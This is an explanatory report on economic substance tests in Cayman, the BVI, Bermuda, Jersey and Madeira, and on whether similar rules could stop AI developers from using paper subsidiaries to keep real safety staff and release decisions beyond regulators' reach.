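# Economic substance tests for AI developers: requiring real local safety staff and decision-making instead of paper subsidiaries

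## What is an economic substance test, and why consider one for AI developers?

An economic substance test is a legal rule that requires a company to have real activity, people, premises and decision-making in the place where it registers or claims a legal benefit. The best-known examples are tax laws. Since 2019, the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Bermuda and other places with little or no corporate tax have required certain companies on their registers to carry out their income-earning work locally. Governments wrote these laws to stop international groups from reporting profits in places where they did nothing. A company that trains powerful AI models could keep its real decisions away from safety regulators by using an entity that has no staff and no power. A substance test might help prevent this, but whether it would work for that purpose is an open question.

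### Companies, subsidiaries and substance

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts, owe tax and be sued in its own name, separately from its owners. One company can also own another. The controlling company is called the parent, the company it controls is its subsidiary, and together they form a group. Every company has a registered office, the address on the official register where courts and authorities can deliver documents. Nobody has to work there, and a single agent's building can be the registered office of thousands of companies.

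Suppose a software group employs 300 engineers in a country that taxes corporate profit at 25 percent. The parent transfers its patents to a new subsidiary on an island with no corporate tax, then pays the subsidiary $40 million a year to use them. The engineers stay where they are, but the group's taxable profit at home falls by $40 million and its tax bill by $10 million. The subsidiary, which consists of a file at a law firm and two directors who visit each spring, reports a profit of $40 million. *OECD Tackling Harmful Tax Practices*, by Elke Asen of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, describes the same pattern, in which patents and their income go to a low-tax place while the research stays in a high-tax one.

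The island subsidiary is a nominal entity, also called a paper subsidiary or letter-box company, which exists in a register but has little or no staff, activity or power to make decisions. Such entities are often legal, and some have ordinary uses, such as holding the shares of a joint venture, but they lack substance. An article in Tax Notes, a specialist publisher, describes substance as a combination of several elements. How much substance a company needs depends on what it does. The UAE Ministry of Finance, for example, defines its test as an adequate economic presence in the country relative to the activities a business undertakes there, so a company that only holds shares needs far less than a bank.

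### Where the tests came from

The standard behind these laws comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that sets international tax standards. In 1998 it adopted four criteria for recognising a tax haven: no or only nominal tax, no effective exchange of information with other countries, a lack of transparency, and no requirement that a company's activity be substantial. The OECD included the activity criterion because a place that never requires real business may be trying to attract investment that comes only for the tax. The criterion then went unused for most of two decades. In 2001 the OECD's Forum on Harmful Tax Practices decided to judge jurisdictions on the other three alone, and it used those three to draw up its 2002 list of uncooperative tax havens.

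Substance requirements returned through the OECD's project against profit shifting, known as BEPS (base erosion and profit shifting). The project made substantial activity a condition for special low tax rates on income that moves easily across borders, such as patent royalties or financing income. But a business that could not meet the condition in a country with a tax break could move to an island with no corporate tax, where no condition applied. Countries with low rates might even abolish their corporate tax to escape the rule. In November 2018, as Tax Notes reported, the OECD extended the condition to places with no or only nominal corporate tax. The new standard ruled out two familiar arrangements for income from patents and other intellectual property. An entity fails if it merely holds assets that people elsewhere created and exploit, or if its only local activity is occasional decisions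 by visiting directors.

The European Union was already pressing the same jurisdictions through a separate process. The Council of the EU's *The EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* (2017) named 17 jurisdictions and set out measures that member states could take against them, from heavier audits to withholding taxes. One criterion was that a jurisdiction should not help offshore structures attract profits that do not reflect real economic activity there. A jurisdiction did not fail just because it had a zero tax rate. Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and Jersey stayed off the list by promising to address the EU's concerns about substance by the end of 2018. The Council paused its screening of the British Virgin Islands and seven other Caribbean jurisdictions because of the storms of September 2017, but still wanted its concerns resolved by the end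 of 2018.

The laws followed almost immediately. Asen names twelve jurisdictions that the OECD reviewed in 2019: Anguilla, the Bahamas, Bahrain, Barbados, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Jersey, the Turks and Caicos Islands and the United Arab Emirates. According to the OECD's *Harmful Tax Practices* (2025), the rules in the first eleven took effect on 1 January 2019. The Emirates had to amend their law to meet the standard, and later introduced a corporate tax and dropped the filing requirement.

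Outside pressure has continued since then. The Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group report to the Council* (2026) describes how the EU listed the Turks and Caicos Islands in October 2022 over weak implementation, removed them in February 2024, and prepared to list them again in February 2026 after the OECD forum urged the islands to back their compliance checks with sanctions. The Official Journal of the European Union's *The EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* (2025) includes Anguilla for failing to put its substance requirements fully into effect. Both territories were among the eight jurisdictions still on the list in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* (2026). The OECD's *BEPS Action 5 jurisdictions make further progress in addressing harmful tax practices* (2026) records full compliance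 in most of the other jurisdictions with substance tests. It seems that these places adopted the tests largely because larger economies threatened them with consequences, and that at least two still enforced them poorly.

### The worry about AI

An AI developer could use a nominal entity in two ways. It could register the company that formally owns or releases a model in a country with weak safety rules, while its researchers and managers keep working elsewhere. A stricter country's regulator may then have no company to supervise. Or the developer could open an office in a country with strict rules but leave every decision about testing, release and withdrawal to the parent company abroad. The regulator would then have a company to supervise, but the local staff could answer letters without being able to delay a launch.

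Brian Nussbaum, who teaches security studies at the University at Albany, raised this worry early, in *Offshore* (2023). He compared AI with offshore finance, where chains of trusts and shell companies keep owners out of reach of any one authority. He imagined a firm that wants to use a text-generating model without safeguards to produce misinformation for a party in a neighbouring country's election, which the law at home might forbid. A holding company in Bermuda could run the algorithm under licence from an Irish firm, on training data from a country with minimal privacy protection, in a data centre it leases in Brazil, and send the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. He also noted that shipowners register large vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape costlier rules. If that works for objects as big and traceable as ships, it ought to be easier for software.

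The example is hypothetical, and it describes a small malicious operator more than a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). Nussbaum acknowledged that the most effective systems then belonged to large firms with much to lose, but expected the technology to spread to less constrained ones. When the article appeared, Bermuda and Guernsey had had tax substance laws for more than four years. Those laws would probably not have helped, because a Bermuda company could hire enough people to manage its licences and contracts, satisfy the tax authority, and still run an untested model.

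Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which a company facing a new rule complies, evades it or leaves the market, and in which companies play governments off against each other. In their model, companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance. A substance test would aim to make one kind of evasion more expensive. In March 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala warned in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one country may move development to another. Spyware offers a partial precedent. An analysis from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes vendors relocating when one jurisdiction tightens its export controls.

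Not everyone regards this movement as a danger. A writer at Human Progress, which favours light regulation, welcomes the idea of "flags of convenience" for AI. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American executive branch could use existing export controls to block a departure, and probably would. Companies can also use the threat to leave as a lobbying argument. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage, or choosing a location for its rules, will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats that warning as part of a mistaken case for giving up safety rules. These objections weaken the prediction that whole laboratories will emigrate, but they apply less to paper subsidiaries, which a company can register abroad without moving any researchers.

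Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply an economic substance test to AI developers, though several proposals come close. Nussbaum proposed requiring large technology firms to police compliance, creating cross-border task forces, and getting help from journalists and whistleblowers. Marwala wants developers to hold "governance passports" as a condition of market access, but these are auditable records of how they train and test their models and do not include any staffing requirement. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* recommends a clause that would cover any company whose systems could foreseeably do substantial harm in the United Kingdom, wherever the company is based. Any claim about how a substance test would affect AI developers is therefore an inference from tax, banking, data protection and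 other fields where regulators have dealt with empty offices.

### Three versions of the idea

A registration version of the test would follow the Cayman model most closely. The place where the entity is registered would require it to carry out core safety activities there: risk evaluation, release decisions, monitoring, incident response and the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). A company that failed the test could face fines and eventually removal from the register, as it can under the tax laws. But a country that attracts AI companies with light rules has little reason to drive them away. The tax havens acted only under pressure from the EU and the OECD, and there is no comparable blacklist for AI. The tax system's information sharing might still be worth copying early. Since 2021, according to the OECD, eleven of the jurisdictions have sent data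 on the substance and activities of local entities to the countries where their parents and owners reside. A safety regulator in the parent's country could use similar reports even if the place of registration imposed no penalties.

In a benefit version of the test, an authority would reserve some legal advantage for developers that pass. Under EU data protection law, a company with its main establishment in one member state can deal mainly with that state's regulator instead of with each national authority separately. An AI law could offer a similar privilege to developers whose safety decisions really happen in the chosen country. A developer that failed the test would lose only the privilege. Tax breaks for patents under the BEPS rules already work this way, since income that does not qualify for the special rate is taxed at the ordinary rate. The OECD found that it could not use this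 penalty in places with no corporate tax, because they had no ordinary rate to apply. Similarly, an AI developer will care about losing a privilege only if the treatment it gets without one is clearly worse.

Under a market-entry version, the customers' country would require a foreign developer to place real staff and decision authority there before offering its models. Decision authority here means the power to delay or withdraw a model, and to have that decision carried out, without the parent company's consent. A developer that failed the test would lose access to the market. For a large economy, this is the heaviest of the penalties, and it needs no cooperation from the place of registration. A small country has less leverage because the developer may stay away. Lancieri and colleagues include withdrawal as an outcome in their model, citing Google and Meta leaving China, and note that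 residents can lose access to the best technology. AI models with freely downloadable weights would be harder to keep out because they need no local seller.

### A yardstick other than income

All the tax tests compare activity with income. The OECD requires an entity to carry out its core income-generating activities, the work central to earning its money, with an adequate number of qualified employees and adequate spending. The software group in the example could therefore satisfy the authorities by either hiring engineers on the island or bringing the $40 million home. Both put the profit and the work back in the same place, which is the tax rule's only purpose.

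Safety has no such match, because a model can do the same damage whichever company books the revenue, and a developer that gives its model away may have no revenue to compare. A subsidiary could also meet the tax standard without employing anyone who assesses the model's dangers. For patents, the core activity is research and development, so a subsidiary full of engineers making a model more capable could pass easily.

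Spending is one possible substitute. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), propose that frontier AI rules should apply to companies that spend above a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power, rather than to models with certain features. Their threshold would determine which companies the law covers. It could also set how much safety work a covered company must do locally, though they do not propose this. Headcount looks less reliable. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* predicts that companies will depend less on specialised human labour as AI improves, and so will choose their locations more freely. A staffing minimum that is meaningful today could become a trivial expense, or bear little relation to how the work gets done. Decision authority is closer to what a safety regulator needs, but it is much harder to determine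 from a company's accounts than income or payroll.

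## How do the Cayman, BVI and Bermuda tests work?

A Cayman company has to prove local substance only if the law covers its type, it carries on one of nine listed activities, and it earns income from that activity. It must then carry out its core income-generating activities (CIGA) in the Islands, have its board direct and manage the business there, and have enough local spending, premises and qualified staff. The British Virgin Islands (BVI), Bermuda and the Crown Dependencies (Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man) wrote their laws to the same OECD standard. The laws differ mostly in who enforces them, which companies are exempt, and the penalties for failing.

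Cayman's Tax Information Authority, part of the government's Department for International Tax Cooperation, decides whether a company passes. Its *Economic Substance For Geographically Mobile Activities* (2019) reduces the law to two principles: the people who do a company's income-earning work must do it in the Islands, and the company must be directed and managed there.

The authority has revised this guidance several times. The latest version listed in Walkers' *Overview of the Cayman Islands economic substance requirements* (2019, updated July 2025) is version 3.2 of July 2022. Conyers' *Cayman Islands* (2025) relies on the same version. Both law firms' guides set out the same three limbs and board rules as the 2019 text. Since 2019, Cayman has brought partnerships into the system, required better proof from companies that claim to pay tax elsewhere, and made outsourcing firms confirm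 what their clients report about them.

### Which companies have to pass

The Cayman law applies to "relevant entities", which include Cayman companies, limited liability companies, foreign companies registered in Cayman and, since 2022, most partnerships. It excludes trusts, investment funds, companies that are tax resident elsewhere, and domestic companies, which do business only within the Islands and do not belong to a multinational group. The investment fund exclusion also covers the entities through which a fund invests, but not the business it ultimately invests in, so a start-up is not exempt merely because a Cayman fund owns it.

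Every registered entity must file a short annual notification telling the authority whether it carries on a listed activity, and the registry will not accept its annual return without one. This applies even to entities outside the test, so many companies file the notification without ever having to show any substance.

The nine relevant activities are kinds of business that a group can easily move between countries. Each has its own list of core activities, shortened here from the Cayman guidance.

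| Relevant activity | What the company does | Core activities |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Takes deposits and lends or invests them | Raising funds, managing risk and capital, hedging, lending, reporting to investors or the regulator |
| Insurance | Accepts risks under insurance contracts | Calculating risk or overseeing the calculation, insuring and reinsuring, reporting |
| Fund management | Manages a fund's securities at its own discretion | Deciding what to hold or sell, calculating risk and reserves, hedging decisions, reporting |
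| Financing and leasing | Provides credit for a return, or leases assets other than land | Agreeing terms, acquiring assets to lease, monitoring agreements and managing their risks |
| Headquarters | Supplies senior managers to its group, or controls or advises on the group's major risks | Taking management decisions, spending on the group's behalf, coordinating its work |
| Distribution and service centre | Resells goods bought from its group, or provides services to it | Transport and storage, managing stock, taking orders, consulting and administration |
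| Shipping | Carries people or cargo by sea, with related services | Managing crew, maintaining ships, tracking deliveries, planning voyages |
| Intellectual property | Holds or earns income from patents, copyrights, trademarks and similar rights | Research and development for patents; branding, marketing and distribution for trademarks |
| Holding company | Only owns shares in other companies, and earns only dividends and capital gains | No list; a weaker test applies |

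A company that carries on two of these activities must pass the test for each. Passive income counts, so a company that only collects interest on a loan to its parent is in the financing business.

An ordinary trading company may fall outside all nine categories. The service-centre category covers only services to the company's own group, and the intellectual property category excludes a business whose patents or trademarks are incidental to its trade. Mourant's *Economic substance requirements for Jersey companies and LLCs* (2026) gives the example of a fizzy drinks manufacturer, which has a valuable trademark but earns its money by selling drinks. By the same reasoning, a company that sells AI subscriptions to the public might never face the test, but a subsidiary that licenses the same model to other companies in its group probably would.

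The last condition is relevant income, meaning the company's gross income from the listed activity. A company with no relevant income in a given year files a nil report and does not have to meet the three limbs. Groups could abuse this by moving income away from the company, so the authority investigates arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid the law, including attempts to suppress income artificially. Jersey's guidance has a similar rule.

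### Core activities in the Islands

A company has to perform only the core activities that produce its income, not every one listed for its type of business. A bank that earns money only from taking deposits, for example, does not have to lend or hedge. Any core activity the company does perform must take place in the Islands. The authority decides what a company does as a matter of fact, so the description of the business in its founding documents does not settle the question.

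Work that is not central to a company's income can be done anywhere. The guidance mentions back-office functions, IT, payroll and legal advice as services a company may buy from abroad if they meet that condition. A company can also ask the authority to consider commercial reasons for doing business across borders, such as needing a specialist who works in only one place.

Mourant's Jersey guide adds a stricter condition for fund management and headquarters companies, whose core work is making decisions. Most of the people making those decisions should be physically present in Jersey. This is closer to what an AI regulator would want than a headcount, because it concerns where the people with authority work, but it doesn't address whether someone abroad can overrule them.

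### The board rules

A Cayman company is directed and managed in the Islands if it meets five conditions:

- The directors, taken together, know enough to run the business.
- The board meets in the Islands as often as its decisions require.
- A quorum, the minimum number of directors for a valid meeting, is present in the Islands at those meetings.
- The minutes show the board taking strategic decisions there.
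- The company keeps the minutes of all its board meetings, and its other appropriate records, in the Islands.

The law does not require every meeting to take place locally. According to Conyers, even a company with very little to do is expected to hold at least one board meeting a year under the current guidance. A company must state in its annual report how many meetings it held inside and outside the Islands. If another company serves as a director, the conditions apply to the individuals who do the work, so a group cannot supply the expertise merely by appointing a corporate director.

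Jersey's version is more demanding. Most board meetings must take place on the island. A sole director who decides by written resolution must be in Jersey when considering and signing it. The minutes should cover every decision, including the options the board considered and rejected. Most importantly, the directors must not be "giving effect to decisions taken outside Jersey", whether they or other people took them. That condition targets boards that merely approve a parent's instructions. It is the hardest of the Jersey rules to check, because competent lawyers can produce minutes that record a full discussion of a decision the parent had already made.

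A Jersey company, ZYX Ltd, might have directors who all live abroad and fly in once a year for a board meeting. Where they live does not matter in itself, since the rules concern where they meet and decide. One meeting a year could be enough if ZYX has a single simple investment and only one real decision to take each year. But if it runs a lending business and the directors agree new loans by email from their homes during the other eleven months, the annual meeting would record decisions already taken outside Jersey. ZYX should then fail this part of the test, however good its minutes are. It should also fail the core activities part, because agreeing loan terms is the core work of a finance company.

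Intellectual property companies can rely even less on visiting directors, because the Cayman guidance applies the OECD's rule against depending on their occasional decisions.

### What counts as adequate

The company must have adequate operating expenditure, an adequate physical presence and an adequate number of qualified staff in the Islands, in proportion to its relevant income there. The Cayman guidance defines adequate as "as much or as good as necessary for the relevant requirement or purpose". Jersey uses a dictionary definition, "enough or satisfactory for a particular purpose". The Cayman authority set no minimum headcount for a given level of income, reasoning that one would be arbitrary and often uneconomical.

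The directors must decide in good faith what is adequate for their company and keep records that justify the decision. The authority can then check timesheets, contracts and industry statistics such as average revenue per employee. If a finance company reports $50 million of income and one part-time clerk, while similar firms employ twenty people for that much business, the authority has a reason to ask questions, but the company has not automatically failed the test.

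Directors can count as staff. In Cayman, a director who personally does core work may reduce or remove the need for other employees. Jersey counts each director as a fraction of a full-time employee, based on time worked. It treats 35 hours a week as full time, so two people who each work 17.5 hours count as one full-time equivalent. The staff together must have suitable qualifications and experience. In Jersey, the count must reflect the people needed for the whole relevant activity, including non-core work.

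This flexibility suits small companies, but it makes the test less predictable. Cayman expects licensed banks, insurers and fund managers to have adequate resources already, because their financial regulator requires them. Other companies have to judge for themselves what is adequate, so two similar companies could reach different answers in good faith.

Jersey's guidance accepts that digitisation and automation may reduce the number of people a company needs. That makes sense for a tax rule, since a bank should not have to employ clerks to do what its software does. But the same allowance could leave an AI developer with almost no local staff. A safety regulator that copied the rule would have to decide which jobs a person must do, however well an AI system could do them.

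### Buying substance from a service provider

A company can pass without employees of its own by outsourcing its core activities to a provider in the Islands, which can be an unrelated firm or another company in the same group. The provider must do the work locally, and the company must be able to monitor and control that work. The work has to be local because the law exists to stop companies from reporting income in one place while carrying out the activity in another.

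The provider's resources then count towards the company's own under the adequacy limb. According to Mourant's Jersey guide, the hours the provider's employees spend on the company count towards its staff, the rooms provided for board meetings count towards its premises, and the provider's fees count towards its local spending. A company with no payroll or lease can therefore report staff, premises and local spending.

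The main safeguard is a ban on double counting. If an employee of the provider spends an hour on one company's core work, no other company can claim that hour. For example, if one employee splits a 35-hour week equally among ten clients, each client can report 3.5 hours, or a tenth of a full-time employee. Without the ban, all ten could report the same full-time employee. Under the Cayman guidance, providers also should not perform a single core task for several companies at once, such as by holding combined board meetings.

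Cayman has since added a check on these claims. According to Conyers, the provider must confirm the company's account of the outsourcing within thirty days, and the authority will not accept the claim without this confirmation. Providers must also register with the tax department. The authority can therefore compare the hours a provider's clients report with the provider's staff numbers, which should expose the crudest overstatements.

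The supervision duty is weak. Somebody at the company has to monitor the provider, but that person may be a professional director with many other appointments, and the provider may have supplied the director too. Firms routinely sell such help. Walkers, for example, offers clients services for meeting the substance requirements through an affiliate. The arrangement can be genuine when the work is routine administration. It would be much less convincing if the company had to judge whether a new AI model was safe to release, because an outside firm may know the procedure but not the model, and may have no power over the people who built it.

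### Two ships, two different tests

The choice of category can matter as much as the amount of work. Suppose two Jersey companies, G and H, each own a cargo ship. G hires the crew, plans the voyages and carries other people's goods for payment. H rents out its ship without a crew to a foreign operator (a bareboat charter).

G is a shipping business whose core activities include managing the crew, maintaining the ship, choosing cargoes and organising routes. Much of that work happens at sea, so a strict rule about location would make the test impossible to pass. Under Cayman's guidance, the authority takes account of core work done in transit, and a ship's master can perform some of it. A Cayman company in G's position would still have to meet the rest of the test in Cayman, including holding its board meetings there.

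H also owns a ship, but it is not in the shipping business because its customer operates the ship. Mourant's Jersey guide suggests that H may be in the finance and leasing business instead. H would then need people in Jersey to agree the terms of the charter, monitor the contract and manage its risks, but it would not need anyone who knows how to run a ship. That distinction is right for tax, since H earns its income by leasing. It would be awkward in a safety test, because a company that owned a dangerous asset could pass by employing competent contract managers.

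### Holding companies

Pure equity holding companies, which only hold shares in other companies and earn only dividends and capital gains, face a reduced test. They must comply with the ordinary filing rules of Cayman company law and have adequate people and premises for holding and managing their shares. They do not have to conduct listed core activities or have their boards direct and manage them from the Islands.

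A passive holding company can often meet the reduced test by using its registered office provider, the firm that already receives its official letters. Under the guidance, this depends on how complex the company's business is, and a company with any other relevant activity must pass the full test for that activity. The reduced test still permits something very close to the nominal entity that economic substance rules are supposed to prevent, because owning shares takes little work and so leaves little to relocate. The company at the top of an AI group may also do nothing except own shares, yet it can appoint and dismiss the boards of the companies below it. A safety test that copied the holding-company rule would therefore apply its lightest requirements to the most powerful company in the group.

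### Companies that pay tax somewhere else

A Cayman company is exempt from the test if it shows that it is tax resident in another country. Under the guidance, it must be subject to corporate income tax there on all its income from the relevant activity. If the other country taxes only part of that income, the company has to satisfy the substance test for the rest. The exemption fits the law's purpose, because a company that already owes tax where it operates is not using Cayman to hide profit from tax.

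Cayman has tightened the evidence it requires from companies that claim foreign tax residence. According to Conyers' *Revised Economic Substance Guidance Notes*, most of the changes in version 3.2 concerned these companies. They must now file a form every year with proof that they are resident elsewhere, such as a certificate, an assessment or a tax return, and proof that the other country's corporate tax system actually applies to them. The Cayman authority then passes the information to that country, which can say whether it recognises the company as a taxpayer.

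The authority rejects claims based on residence in places without a corporate income tax. Conyers' October 2025 guide lists Anguilla, the Bahamas, Bahrain, Barbados, Bermuda, the BVI, the Turks and Caicos Islands and the United Arab Emirates, although the Emirates had already introduced a corporate tax by then. Partnerships have a little more freedom, because one whose effective management is in another jurisdiction can leave the Cayman test if that jurisdiction either taxes it or applies a similar substance test.

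For federal income tax, the United States can disregard a subsidiary as a separate entity and treat its income as the parent's. Cayman accepts such a subsidiary as tax resident abroad if its parent is a US corporation and it can prove its status. Under the 2019 guidance, the proof could be a statement that the parent's US tax return included all the subsidiary's income, signed under penalty of perjury by an outside tax adviser or a senior officer.

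An American AI developer could therefore own a Cayman subsidiary with no local substance and still comply with the law. The US tax authority would know about the income, which is enough for the tax rule. But the exemption would not help a safety regulator find out who controls the model, or give it anyone to question. A registration version of the test for AI would need a different exemption, perhaps for companies that a competent safety regulator already supervises elsewhere.

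### When the law presumes failure

Intellectual property gets the strictest treatment because a group can move a patent by signing a contract. An ordinary intellectual property company passes the test by doing the work that creates the asset's value, which means research and development for patents, or branding, marketing and distribution for trademarks. In exceptional cases, it may rely on other core activities, such as making strategic decisions about the asset and bearing the main risks of developing it.

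The law treats a company as a high-risk intellectual property business if it meets three conditions: (1) it did not create the asset; (2) it acquired the asset from its own group, or by paying somebody in another country to do the research; and (3) it licenses the asset to companies in its group, or earns income from it through their work. The authority then presumes that the company has failed the test, even if some core activities take place in the Islands, and the company has to prove otherwise.

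To rebut the presumption, the company must show that it closely controls how the asset is developed, improved, maintained, protected and used to earn money, and that it has done so in the past. An adequate number of full-time, qualified employees must have exercised that control. The 2019 guidance requires employees who "permanently reside and perform their activities within the Islands", and Walkers uses the same wording. Conyers writes "reside and/or perform", under which an employee who flew in to work might qualify. The stricter reading fits better with the guidance's table of acceptable cases, which requires both residence and local work.

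The company must also provide detailed business plans that explain the commercial reason for holding the asset in the Islands, information about its employees' experience, qualifications, contracts and length of service, and evidence that decisions are actually made there. The authority can ask for more. The company can't rely on its own plausible judgment, as it can under the adequacy rules.

The software group from the earlier example would fall into this category, since its island subsidiary took over patents that engineers had developed at home and licensed them back for $40 million a year. Hiring engineers on the island after the transfer would help but might not be enough, because the company must show that local people also controlled the asset in the past. The group would have a much better case for patents that the new engineers developed themselves.

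Other regulators may find the reversed burden of proof the most useful part of the tax test. An authority rarely knows as much about a group as the group does, so it could spend years asking for documents to prove that a local office is empty. Requiring the company to prove that the office is real makes delay work against the company. The presumption is also narrow, so it does not impose the same burden on every business in the Islands.

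### Fines, striking off and reports abroad

A company that has to meet the test must file a report within twelve months of the end of its financial year. The report covers the company's income, spending, premises, staff, core activities, board meetings and any outsourcing, and identifies its parents and ultimate owner. The authority can demand further records, and the company has to keep them for six years.

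If the company fails the test, the authority issues a notice with its reasons, the penalty and any action the company must take. The company can appeal. Mourant's *Economic substance in the Cayman Islands* puts the fine at up to CI$10,000 (US$12,195) for the first year of failure, plus up to CI$100,000 (US$121,951) if the company fails again the following year. Walkers describes the same Cayman dollar amounts as fixed penalties and converts them at a different exchange rate, to US$12,500 and US$125,000.

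If a company fails the test two years in a row, the authority notifies the Registrar of Companies, who applies to the Grand Court. The court can order the company to take specific steps or declare it defunct, which leads to its removal from the register. Removal is a serious threat to a company that holds assets and contracts in its own name, but less so to a group that can transfer everything to a new company first. However, the authority can investigate arrangements designed to get around the law.

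Late filing carries a separate penalty of CI$5,000, plus CI$500 for each day the failure continues. A company more than ten days late could therefore owe more than one that files on time but fails the test for the first time. Knowingly supplying false information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to CI$10,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Directors and other officers commit the same offence if the company acted with their consent or because of their neglect.

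The fines on companies are small compared with the tax at stake. The software group saved $10 million a year through its island subsidiary. If that subsidiary were in Cayman, the first fine would be about 0.1 percent of the annual saving, and the larger one about 1.2 percent. A group that expected no other consequence could treat both fines as an operating cost.

Reports to foreign tax authorities are probably a stronger deterrent. When a company fails the test, Cayman sends its information to the tax authorities where its immediate parent, ultimate parent and ultimate owner reside. It also shares information about high-risk intellectual property companies and those that claim foreign tax residence. The parent's tax authority can then examine the $40 million under its own rules, and the resulting bill could be far larger than any Cayman fine. Under the 2019 guidance, a country had to opt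 in to receive these reports, so the deterrent depends on foreign authorities choosing to receive the information and using it.

Cayman has also become stricter about administration. Walkers' *Understanding DITC enforcement* (2026) describes more supervision, data-matching and enforcement by the tax department across its reporting regimes. Appleby's *Important Cayman Islands Industry Advisory* notes that the department will no longer send reminder emails before substance filings are due. These changes may not affect where companies do their work.

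### How the BVI, Bermuda and Jersey differ

The BVI and Bermuda use the same basic test but chose different regulators. The BVI's Economic Substance (Companies and Limited Partnerships) Act, 2018 made the International Tax Authority the regulator. Bermuda's Economic Substance Act 2018 made the Registrar of Companies the regulator, so the office that kept the register also judged substance. In Cayman, the tax authority has to notify a separate registrar before a court can remove a company.

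The four jurisdictions also differ in how they exempt companies that are tax resident elsewhere. Under the BVI and Bermuda laws, tax residence in a jurisdiction on the EU's blacklist did not count. A Jersey company stops being resident in Jersey if its central management and control are in another country, it is tax resident in that country, and the top company tax rate there is at least 10 percent. In Cayman, the exemption depends on whether the other country's corporate tax covers the income in question. A group with the same structure in all four places might therefore have to pass the substance test in some and not in others.

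The fines are higher in the BVI and Bermuda. As first enacted, the BVI law set a penalty of $5,000 to $20,000 for a first failure and up to $200,000 for a second. For high-risk intellectual property companies, the maximums were $50,000 and $400,000. Bermuda could impose civil penalties of up to $250,000. Even the highest fine, $400,000, equals only 4 percent of the software group's annual tax saving.

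## Do substance tests change what companies really do?

Substance tests change how companies behave, but often by less than the rules seem to demand. Some groups close their empty subsidiaries. Others hire people, share the same few people among several companies, or move jobs between subsidiaries. The most detailed evidence comes from European rules that resemble the Cayman, BVI and Bermuda tests, because the islands publish too little data for economists to follow individual companies and workers.

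### Madeira's job requirement

Madeira, a Portuguese island in the Atlantic, has offered international companies low or zero tax since the late 1980s. In 2009 and 2010 its tax zone had about 3,000 companies, and more than 90 percent of them employed nobody. A Portuguese investigation published in 2011 found more than 400 companies in one room of 100 square metres. *Treasure Islands, Real Jobs?* (Cabral, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when these companies suddenly had to employ people.

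Until the end of 2011, nearly all of them paid no corporate tax on their foreign business. Portugal's bailout agreement of May 2011 ruled out extending the exemption. From 2012, a company could leave, pay the ordinary rate of 25 percent, or pay 4 percent (5 percent from 2013) on profit up to a limit that depended on how many jobs it provided. These limits, listed in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4.12.2020 on aid scheme SA.21259* (2020), had applied to newer companies since 2007.

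| Jobs in the company | Profit taxed at the low rate, up to | Maximum tax benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | €2 million | €420,000 |
| 3–5 | €2.6 million | €546,000 |
| 6–30 | €16 million | €3.36 million |
| 31–50 | €26 million | €5.46 million |
| 51–100 | €40 million | €8.4 million |
| More than 100 | €150 million | €31.5 million |

Under these brackets, a company that went from five workers to six could gain up to €2.8 million a year in extra tax relief, while the average worker in the zone cost about €27,000 a year, including social security. In 2013 the Commission let Portugal raise the profit limits by 36.7 percent without requiring more jobs. A safety rule with fixed staffing brackets could have the same flaw, because one more hire might be worth millions to a developer regardless of what work that person did.

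To see who filled the jobs, Cabral and colleagues matched the zone's list of licensed companies to an annual Portuguese survey of almost every private employer outside farming. The survey gives each worker and company a permanent number, so the researchers could identify people who worked for several companies at once. The study covers 2009 to 2014.

The number of workers in the zone hardly changed, from 1,782 in 2010 to 1,704 in 2014. But 925 of the 2014 workers had arrived since 2010, and their contracts were different. The share of part-time workers rose from 4.0 to 13.4 percent, the share working for several companies from 3.6 to 11.5 percent, and the share on temporary contracts from 34.6 to 45.8 percent.

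Many companies left. Of the 2,921 in the zone in 2010, only 1,348 were still there in 2014, and those without workers were about 30 percentage points more likely to go. The requirement therefore removed many nominal entities, but it also drove away companies with real staff. Cabral and colleagues compared the zone's workers with people elsewhere in Portugal of similar age, pay and education in the same industries. By October 2011, five months after the announcement and before the new rule applied, the zone's workers were 23 percentage points more likely to have dropped out of the survey, mostly because their employers had left. Some may have found work the survey doesn't cover, such as government jobs or self-employment. Interviews from the time suggest companies left mainly because other low-tax places in Europe had no such job requirement.

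By 2014 the total pay of established workers who stayed was 7.5 percent higher than that of comparable workers elsewhere, and they were more likely to work part-time or for several companies. Newcomers earned about 30 percent less than the established workers, even after the economists adjusted for differences in education, experience and occupation. The gap was about 50 percent for newcomers who joined a previously empty company. Cabral and colleagues suggest that these companies may have valued the work less. A company that hires mainly to reach a quota has little reason to pay for expertise, though low pay doesn't prove that a job is fake.

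Passing the test was also cheap. Among companies that already had workers, the average one had seven and made a gross profit of about €27 million. It needed 44 more employees to have all that profit taxed at the low rate. The economists estimated that the tax and the extra wages together would have taken 8.9 percent of the profit, compared with 25 percent under the ordinary rate.

Across the whole zone, wages and social security came to about €48 million in 2010, or 4.6 percent of the roughly €1 billion that companies saved in tax. By 2014 labour costs equalled a little over a fifth of the tax savings, but this was because the savings had fallen to about €218 million. The wage bill had barely changed, so companies were not paying for many more people.

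### What Portugal counted as a job

Staff sharing was easy in Madeira because Portugal's definition of a job allowed it. The European Commission, which must approve such regional tax breaks, investigated how Portugal had applied the brackets and found that Portugal counted any employment relationship as a job, whatever the hours. So a part-time worker or board member could count as a whole job at each of several companies. From 2013, Portugal looked only at the jobs companies declared in December, so someone who had worked for one month could count for the year. It also accepted jobs outside Madeira, and even outside the EU.

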